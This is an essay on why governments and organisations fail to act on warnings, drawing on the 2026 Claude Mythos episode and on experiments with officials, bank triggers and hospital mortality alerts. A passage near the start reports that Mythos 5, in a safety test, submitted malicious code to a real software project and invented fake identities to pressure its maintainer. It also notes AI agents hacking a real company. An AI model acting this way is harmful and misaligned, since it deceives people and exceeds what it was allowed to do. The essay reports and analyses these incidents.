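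In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, calls it the first model since GPT-2 to be withheld in this way. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure access to the model so that they could fix their software first.

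Zvi accepted Anthropic's account of the model's abilities even though he could not test them. The company had shown real bugs, and he reasoned that the largest technology and security firms would not have joined if the claims were false. Anthropic also gave up sales, which made the warning more believable, since a company that only wanted publicity could have sold the model widely. Amodei says selling it to everyone would have been "much more economically rational".

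Vance was "alarmed", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gokmen (2026) summarises. After a White House briefing, he warned the heads of the main AI companies on a call that such models could enable cyberattacks that local governments were not ready for. Officials asked Anthropic to pause plans to give more infrastructure operators access to Mythos. The White House put its national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, in charge of the response and considered an order to establish formal oversight of the most advanced models.

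The order President Trump signed early in the summer was milder. It set up a voluntary 30-day safety review of companies' new models and exempted open models, which anyone can download and modify.

In June the government went much further, imposing export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which forced the company to suspend access to both. The government lifted the controls by the end of the month, a decision Ticong (2026) reported on 1 July in *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*. Fable 5 could go on wider release, while Mythos 5 returned only to a limited group of approved American organisations.

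One could see the controls as a panicked response that the government soon regretted, or as a sensible pause while it checked the models. If nobody depends on a model, a short suspension gives the government time and does little harm. But Mythos 5 was a tool for finding and fixing flaws, so suspending it would have slowed defenders too, while attackers could have kept working with other tools.

In July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that the model began the same attack in 83% of reruns from one point in the test, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The incident is better evidence for testing models carefully than for the June controls, because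 Anthropic had switched off its general-release safeguards for the test and officials in June could not have known the result.

### Did a demonstration succeed where scores had failed?

Officials may have ignored benchmark scores and acted once a model had broken into real software. This would fit the laboratory finding that people remember stories longer than statistics. An unknown flaw in an official's own browser is also easier to picture than a rise from 10% to 50% on apprentice-level tasks.

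But Mythos also provided new information. Someone who concluded in 2025 that AI could complete beginner-level hacking tasks half the time, and in April 2026 that it could find unknown flaws in every major operating system, should have been more worried in April, however the news reached them. Suppose an official had put the chance of a major AI-enabled attack within a year at 3%, raised it to 20% after Mythos, and thought that precautions would cost a tenth of the loss they would prevent if an attack occurred. The official would have been right to wait in 2025 and to act in 2026. Anyone claiming that the official had discounted the earlier scores would have to show that those scores already justified an estimate above 10%.

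Officials could also respond to the news of Mythos by asking one company to hold back one model, which would require little of the government. The 2025 scores reflected a trend across the industry that no single request would have stopped.

Later events make the demonstration theory less convincing. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had hacked a real company, Hugging Face, and Astra had taken over a well-defended computer in a test. Both were demonstrations, yet Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, found "almost no substantive response" in Washington, even after more than 1,300 computer scientists had called for a slowdown. The public resignation of an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, finally prompted proposals in Congress to investigate the companies. His resignation was a vivid story, but it also came eight weeks before an election.

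In April, the people giving warnings wanted software companies to fix flaws before criminals found them, while in September many wanted the whole industry to slow down, which would be far more expensive and might benefit China. Officials who compare costs and losses would respond more readily to the first request, even if both warnings were equally believable. Researchers could isolate the effect of a demonstration by briefing officials on the same ability, making the same request, and varying only whether the officials see a score or a live attack.

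Some officials believed the warnings and still did nothing, and better evidence would have made little difference to them. Michael Garcia, who left the government's cybersecurity agency in June, told Sanger and Volz that people there had "a fear of getting ahead of the president". He had also seen technology executives call Trump to object to planned policies, which the government then changed or dropped.

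Others doubted the motives of the people giving the warning. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, called Coxon's resignation part of a coordinated campaign to scare the public, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia blamed the cybersecurity industry. Nvidia would be left with unsold chips in a slowdown, so Huang's motives deserve the same scrutiny.

### The president's answer

On 10 September, a reporter asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. He said he had none and that his concern was what would happen "if we don't win AI". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had recently put the risk of mass extinction over the next decade at more than 10%.

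Hubinger's 10% figure is a personal judgement rather than a test result. There is no base rate for human extinction, and many computer scientists think such warnings are inflated, so a president could reasonably give the figure little weight. But even if he thought there was only a 1 in 100 chance that it was right, and that the risk was otherwise zero, the overall risk would be 0.1%, equivalent on average to about 340,000 American deaths. To have no concern at all, he would have to be almost certain that Hubinger was wrong.

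Trump's point about China is a better argument because it concerns whether the precaution would work. If the US slowed down and China did not, America might lose its lead without making anyone safer. Anthropic faced the same question over pausing alone, and in both cases the answer depends on what the rival would do. An agreement with China would change the calculation. Xi Jinping was due in Washington within two weeks, but Trump talked about the state dinner when he brought up the visit.

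Sanger and Volz contrast his attitude with the "1 percent doctrine" of Dick Cheney, vice president at the time of the 11 September attacks, who held that the government had to act on even a remote chance that terrorists would get a nuclear weapon. Cheney's rule can also go wrong, because a 1% risk does not justify a precaution that costs more than a hundredth of the loss it would prevent.

### Acting before there is proof

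Governments that wait for proof of a danger may have too little time left to prepare, but if they act early they may spend money on a danger that never comes. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the evidence dilemma. Ben Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University told Sanger and Volz that the only two ways to respond to exponential growth are "too early or too late".

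Suppose AI becomes dangerous to hospitals when it can carry out a hack that would take an expert 32 hours, and that protecting hospitals takes a year. If the length of task that AI can manage doubles every four months, it will double three times in that year, so the government has to start when AI can manage only four-hour tasks. At that point, a test will show that hospitals are in no danger. If the length doubles only once a year, the government can wait until AI can manage 16-hour tasks.

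Suppose also that the protections cost $1 billion a year to keep up, and that each year without them after the danger arrives costs $20 billion. The result of each choice is then:

| Government starts when AI can manage | Doubling every four months | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 4-hour hacks | Ready on time | Ready two years early, wasting $2 billion |
| 16-hour hacks | Eight months late, losing $13.3 billion | Ready on time |

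Starting early is the better choice if the chance of the faster pace is above about 13% (2/15.3), so the government doesn't need to prove that hospitals are in danger, or even that the faster pace is likely. But if the protections cost $10 billion a year, the chance would have to be above 60%, and waiting for better evidence could well be right.

Preparing faster is another way to limit the harm from being wrong. If hospitals could install the protections in four months, the government could safely wait until AI managed 16-hour hacks, even at the faster pace. Precautions that are easy to reverse also help. When Anthropic put safeguards on Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them, it said it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

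Governments can also gain time by learning what a model can do before the public does. Amodei says that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, and that many companies secured their systems in between. He has an interest in saying so, but four months is more useful than none. The review that Trump set up gives the government 30 days, and only for models whose makers choose to take part.

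## Tests of ways to make warnings harder to ignore

Researchers have tested several ways to get officials to take figures more seriously, and lawmakers have gone further by requiring officials to act once a figure crosses a set threshold. Most of the experiments were about the quality of services or the value of programmes rather than dangers, and few checked whether people also became more likely to act on bad warnings.

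### Taking the research to the mayor

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested whether mayors would act on research if someone told them about it. They randomly selected 881 of 1,818 Brazilian mayors attending a 2016 convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of municipalities in the control group were sending such letters. Attending the session raised the probability of sending them by 10 percentage points. Being invited raised it by only about 4 points, because most invited mayors did not attend.

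Few experiments on officials follow real decisions for so long, so this experiment is good evidence that some useful findings go unused because nobody has told officials about them. But the letters were cheap and brought in money, whereas officials must spend money to act on most warnings. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked just as well. In a separate experiment with 764 municipal officials, they found that about a quarter did not change their estimates after seeing a study's result.

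A risk officer who reports directly to the board does a similar job inside a company.

### Asking for reasons

Researchers tested whether people make a judgement more carefully when they have to explain it, first with 889 of the Danish councillors who took part in the 2014 survey and later with members of the public. The task was like the earlier comparison of schools, except that the two suppliers, one public and one private, provided care for the elderly. The researchers told some participants beforehand that they would have to write an argument for their answer that they could use in a discussion with someone who disagreed.

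The table gives the estimated share of correct answers among people with the strongest views about public and private services:

| | Result they disliked | Result they liked |
|---|---|---|
| Councillors, no reasons required | 57% | 92% |
| Councillors, reasons required | 44% | 98% |
| Public, no reasons required | 32% | 83% |
| Public, reasons required | 47% | 81% |

Having to give reasons significantly increased the bias among councillors. It seems to have reduced the bias among the public, although that result was only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

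In another experiment, councillors who had to give reasons spent 29 seconds looking at the figures, compared with 24 for those who didn't, so they weren't being lazy. But they may have used the extra time to prepare a defence. Experienced councillors tended to cite the figures when the figures suited them, and more often wrote about something else, such as fairness or staff training, when they didn't. The requirement had no effect on councillors who had first won office a year earlier, so the researchers suspect that politicians learn to argue this way on the job. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the main result, which makes it less certain.

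The wording of the task may also have mattered. Participants had to say what they would emphasise to persuade an opponent, which encourages one-sided argument. Asking them which result would have changed their minds might have worked better. An outside check may also help. In an earlier experiment, US state legislators who received letters about the risks of making false statements were less likely to get a bad rating from fact-checkers afterwards.

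A law requiring ministers to explain why they rejected a warning could therefore lead them to give better excuses without improving their decisions. Hospital managers and engineers might respond more like the public because they don't have to defend a party's position, but this experiment did not include them.

### Two minutes of training

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, asked 1,894 national security officials from more than 40 countries to estimate the chances that various statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true only 57% of the time. Answering 50% to everything would have given a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better), and 68% of the officials scored worse.

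Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials spent about two minutes reading an explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who did not read it (lower is better). About 91% of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers, so the training made officials more cautious without teaching them much about which statements were true. On average, they still did slightly worse than if they had answered 50% every time.

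Warning people about overconfidence has an effect, which is surprising because warning them about hindsight bias has no discernible effect. Perhaps overconfidence is easier to correct because anyone can move an answer towards 50%. Officials took the survey straight after the training, so nobody knows whether the effect would last a month. Friedman cites longer courses that also improved people's judgements, some with lasting effects.

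People may take a warning more seriously when they are less certain that they are safe. An official who is 95% sure that a plant is safe puts the chance of an accident at 5%. If training lowers that confidence to 85%, the official's estimate rises to 15%, and a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss from an accident becomes worth taking.

But the same habit would cause many false alarms about rare dangers. Friedman advises officials to put the chance of an outcome they consider unlikely closer to 40% than to 10%. That advice fits his survey, in which statements that officials rated 10% likely to be true were true 32% of the time. A manager who applied it to the 1,000 boilers, 2% of which are cracked, would replace nearly all of them.

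Friedman's officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were asked to judge. He asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the reverse. The two groups' average answers should add up to about 100%, but over 280 questions of this kind, they added up to 110%. The officials therefore rated an event about 10 points more likely, on average, when asked about it than when asked about its opposite. A safety officer could use this effect by asking how likely equipment is to fail instead of how likely it is to hold, but this would make people more worried about sound equipment as well as faulty equipment. Friedman recommends considering several possibilities together.

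### Comparisons and calculators

Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested aids that make the size of an effect easier to grasp. They asked 191 US government officials for the highest cost at which they would fund each of six imaginary programmes. Each description stated how many people the programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it had achieved its goal or only a step towards it.

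Combining these facts takes some work. Suppose an advertisement reaches a million people and makes 10% of them click on a link, 1 in 100 of those who click joins a health group, and the effect lasts a year. The programme's impact is then 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 1, or 1,000 person-years.

Toma and Bell measured how strongly officials responded to impact with an elasticity, e:

change in value = (change in impact)^e

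An elasticity of 1 means that someone values a programme with ten times the impact ten times as much. Without help, the officials had an elasticity of 0.33, so they valued such a programme only 2.1 times as much. Seeing two versions of a programme side by side raised their elasticity to 0.59, which means they valued ten times the impact 3.9 times as much. A calculator that showed the yearly cost per person helped almost as much, raising the elasticity to 0.53. In a similar experiment with 500 members of the public, using both aids together roughly doubled the improvement.

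An elasticity of 1 isn't necessarily right, since an official may value launching a programme whatever its impact, or have a budget too small to pay ten times as much. But the calculator gave officials no new information, so if it changed their answers, their original answers can't have reflected only what they wanted. The side-by-side result is harder to interpret, because showing officials two versions that differed only in impact may have hinted at what the researchers wanted them to notice. Only 13% of the officials invited took part, and they were not spending real money.

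The same arithmetic works for dangers. Suppose a fault affects 40 plants, each of which has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of an explosion that would kill ten people, and a repair lasts 25 years. Without the repair, the expected number of deaths over that period is 5 (40 × 25 × 10 ÷ 2,000). If the repairs cost $20 million in total, each life saved costs $4 million. A director can compare this figure with what the company pays to save lives elsewhere, which is hard to do with "1 in 2,000". The aid would also show when a repair isn't worth its cost, so it should reduce overreaction as well as neglect. Other format changes, such as giving percentages instead of phrases or sample sizes instead of confidence intervals, had smaller or less consistent effects in the experiments described earlier.

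### A rule for failing banks

None of this helps if an official believes the number and still does nothing. A trigger addresses that by fixing the response in advance. Congress created one for banks in 1991, after critics blamed regulators for acting too late during the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s.

The rules, known as prompt corrective action, depend on a bank's capital, which is the value of its assets minus what it owes. Capital absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the government fund that insures them. The rules use several ratios, but in simplified form they work like this:

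| Capital as a share of assets | Category | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | Well capitalised | None |
| 4–5% | Adequately capitalised | Few restrictions |
| Below 4% | Undercapitalised | Bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Below 3% | Significantly undercapitalised | Stricter measures |
| 2% or less | Critically undercapitalised | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

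If the accounts are accurate, a bank that closes with capital of 2% can still repay its depositors, and the insurance fund loses nothing.

The rules did not work as intended in the financial crisis. *Bank Regulation* (2011), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, found that 569 banks fell below the 4% line or its equivalents between 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the fund money. Another 25 banks failed without triggering the rules. The median loss was 27.7% of assets for failed banks that had triggered the rules and 29.1% for those that had not. After allowing for differences in the banks' condition, GAO found that the rules might have reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

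This comparison may understate the rules' benefits. One group had only 25 banks, so a modest benefit could easily go undetected. Officials also told GAO that banks hold extra capital to stay above the thresholds, and a bank that survived for this reason would not appear among the 569. The 90-day rule gives potential buyers time to examine a failing bank, which officials said leads to higher bids. But some people in the industry said the rules deter investors who might have rescued a bank, because they would lose their entire investment if regulators closed it.

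### Why the trigger came too late

Capital is a lagging indicator, meaning it changes only after other signs of trouble have appeared. Suppose a bank has $100 million of loans, $94 million of deposits and $6 million of capital, so it counts as well capitalised. Borrowers stop paying on $10 million of the loans. The bank's capital stays at $6 million until it admits it won't get some of the money back. When it writes off half of those loans, its capital falls to $1 million on assets of $95 million, or 1.1%. The bank goes from the best category to the worst in one step, so regulators have no chance to use the stages in between. Nearly half of the banks that failed after triggering the rules had been undercapitalised for six months or less.

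The unpaid loans would have been a better trigger. In GAO's statistical model, an ordinary-sized rise in unpaid loans (one standard deviation) increased a bank's chance of failing within a year from 2.8% to 7.8%. Using several indicators from early 2008, the model estimated an average failure risk of about 20% for the banks that later failed without triggering the rules, compared with 3% for healthy banks. Most of the indicators came from research published in the 1990s, so GAO did not choose those to fit the crisis, but it devised one, a measure of how concentrated a bank's lending was, after the crisis had begun.

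But an earlier trigger will cause more false alarms. Suppose 30 banks in 1,000 are going to fail, and an early indicator flags 24 of them along with 97 healthy ones. Each failure of a bank that had triggered the rules cost the fund $246 million on average. If early action halves that loss, the fund saves about $3 billion across the 24 failing banks, so acting on all 121 alarms is worthwhile as long as it costs less than about $24 million per bank. Ordering a bank to stop making risky loans might cost less than that, but closing a healthy bank would probably cost far more.

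Regulators believed the early signs enough to put more than 80% of the failed banks on a watch list, for over a year on average. But in many cases they took no enforcement action or acted only in the last days before the bank failed. The law also set standards for things other than capital, such as management and loan quality, but it let regulators decide whether to enforce them, and they rarely did. GAO's *Bank Supervision*, published in 1991, had already recommended triggers tied to specific unsafe practices.

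Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in 2023, although GAO notes that both had strong capital the year before. Supervisors had noticed problems at both banks as early as 2018, but GAO found that they had issued no enforcement actions. In 2024, GAO asked Congress to consider triggers for supervisory action based on factors such as interest rate exposure. Congress had not acted by February 2026, according to GAO.

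### Letters to hospitals

The English system of mortality alerts, which helped expose the failures at Mid Staffordshire, requires much less of the people who receive a warning. Each month, a unit at Imperial College London checks deaths from 122 conditions and procedures at every general hospital trust. If deaths stay far enough above the expected number, the unit writes to the trust's chief executive and tells the regulator, now the Care Quality Commission. The regulator usually asks the trust to review patients' notes and show what it has done.

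*Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) studied 172 of these alerts from 2011 to 2013. It used an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before an event with the trend afterwards. The risk of death, adjusted for the kinds of patients treated, rose by about 5% a month in the year before an alert, then fell by 61% within nine months after it.

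Much of that fall would probably have happened anyway because of regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose 1,000 hospital units give equally good care and each expects six deaths a quarter. In any quarter, about 20 of them will have 12 or more deaths by chance. The next quarter, those 20 will average about six deaths, even if nobody reads the letters sent to them.

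The timing supports this explanation. Letters went out about three months after deaths had crossed the threshold. Deaths for the condition concerned averaged 3.8 a month in the quarter leading up to an alert and 2.5 a month in the next quarter, before most trusts could have responded to a letter. They later settled at around 2.1. Most of the fall therefore came too early for the letters to explain it. Some hospitals may have been watching their own figures and acted before the letter arrived, as interviews at several of them suggested.

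Cecil and colleagues estimate that chance alone could have caused up to 49 of the 255 alerts in that period (19%), and say the true share may be higher. Regression to the mean can also affect the other alerts, since a hospital with a real problem is most likely to cross the threshold when it is also unlucky. The study left out repeat alerts for the same condition, the cases where deaths were most likely to have stayed high. It had no comparison group of hospitals that crossed the threshold but received no letter, so it can't show how many lives the alerts saved, if any.

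Hospitals' own findings are more encouraging. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) examined 154 alerts that the regulator had followed up. Trusts found care that they could improve after 69% of these alerts and coding problems after 50%. After 25%, they thought that failings might have affected patients' outcomes. Staff reviewed 3,856 sets of notes, or about 100 for each alert in this last group. These findings don't show that the alerts were especially good at identifying bad care, because reviewers might find something to improve in almost any set of notes. However, the trusts were judging themselves, and Mid Staffordshire's own review had missed serious failings, so the 25% may be too low.

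The regulator followed up 44% of alerts when a trust had already had one for the same condition within a year, compared with 79% of other alerts. Officials may have been getting used to the alarms, or they may have wanted to avoid duplicating an open investigation.

More false alarms are tolerable when an alert leads to an inquiry than when it closes a bank. In the boiler example, replacing all 116 boilers that set off the indicator costs $1.16 million. If an inspector can open a boiler and reliably find any crack for $500, checking all 116 and replacing the 18 cracked ones costs $238,000. Inspection reduces the cost of each false alarm from $10,000 to $500, even though the indicator is no more accurate.

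### Showing legislators what AI can do

CivAI, a nonprofit founded by Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara, tries to make the dangers of AI more vivid by giving officials live demonstrations. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* describes a 2025 demonstration for legislative staff in California that featured fraudulent emails, fake news stories and deepfakes. Josh Lowenthal, a member of the state assembly, let CivAI clone his face and voice, and called the event "a wake-up call for policymakers". Michael Moore, an election security official in Arizona who has shown CivAI's material to colleagues, said that more people now tell him they "really get it".

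All the evidence that these demonstrations persuade anyone comes from the people who gave them or took part in them. Lowenthal volunteered, and he was already a technology entrepreneur on the committee that deals with privacy. Nobody compared legislators who saw a demonstration with similar ones who did not, or checked what either group did later. The experiments on memory give some reason to expect that people will remember a demonstration longer than a statistic. But a legislator who sees a convincing deepfake learns only that such fakes are possible, not how often criminals use them or how much harm they do.

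In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk based on slides by his colleague Ella Guest, Kevin Wei (2025) of the research organisation RAND recommends testing AI models for abilities that officials already care about and can act on, for example through export controls. He describes tests ranging from multiple-choice questions, which are cheap but unrealistic, to trials that measure how much a model helps people with a task, which are realistic but expensive. He says the result should come with an estimate of the real-world risk, a threshold and a possible response, because an official may have only a minute to read it.

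This advice is sensible and covers both belief and action. It also helps when each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, because a series of separate scores can hide a large total increase. But Wei is drawing on experience as a practitioner and offers no test of whether officials act more often when testers follow the advice. It could also distort what testers measure. Wei accepts that the abilities most likely to move officials may not be the most worrying ones. If every tester chose dangers already covered by law, officials might hear little about new ones.

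### False alarms and gaming

The remedies address different points of failure, and they can go wrong in different ways:

| Remedy | Point of failure | Effect on false alarms | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefings | Reaching | More, if briefers bring every worry | Choose which studies to present |
| Duty to give reasons | Believing | Unknown | Argue about something other than the figure |
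| Training against overconfidence | Believing | More for rare dangers | Claim uncertainty to avoid deciding |
| Comparisons and calculators | Believing | Probably fewer | Choose a flattering comparison |
| Triggers | Acting | More, the earlier they operate | Change the figure or the threshold |
| Alerts that require an inquiry | Reaching and acting | Many, but cheap | Change the records or review them leniently |
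| Demonstrations | Believing | Probably more | Show only the most frightening case |

Triggers give people the strongest reason to cheat, because they attach a penalty to a number. Suppose a regulator has to shut any plant where more than 2% of the boilers are cracked, and one plant has 24 cracked boilers out of 1,000. If its inspectors reclassify five of the cracks as scratches, the rate falls to 1.9% and the plant stays open, though it is as dangerous as before. Similarly, a bank just above the 4% line has a reason to delay admitting that a loan has gone bad. Organisations that set their own limits can change them instead, as Lehman did and as AI companies can with their thresholds.

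It is hard to know how often trusts respond to alerts by changing their data to look better. Cecil, Bottle and colleagues studied alerts for heart attacks and sepsis and found that most trusts had changed their data afterwards. The changes lowered both observed and expected deaths but raised the adjusted risk by 1–5%, so on average they did not make the trusts look better, although they may have done so for a few.

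Auditors can make cheating harder by checking what an organisation has changed. If an outside inspector opens 50 of the 981 boilers that the plant now lists as sound, the chance of finding any of the five hidden cracks is only about 23%. An inspector who asks for a list of reclassified boilers can find all five cracks by opening only five boilers.
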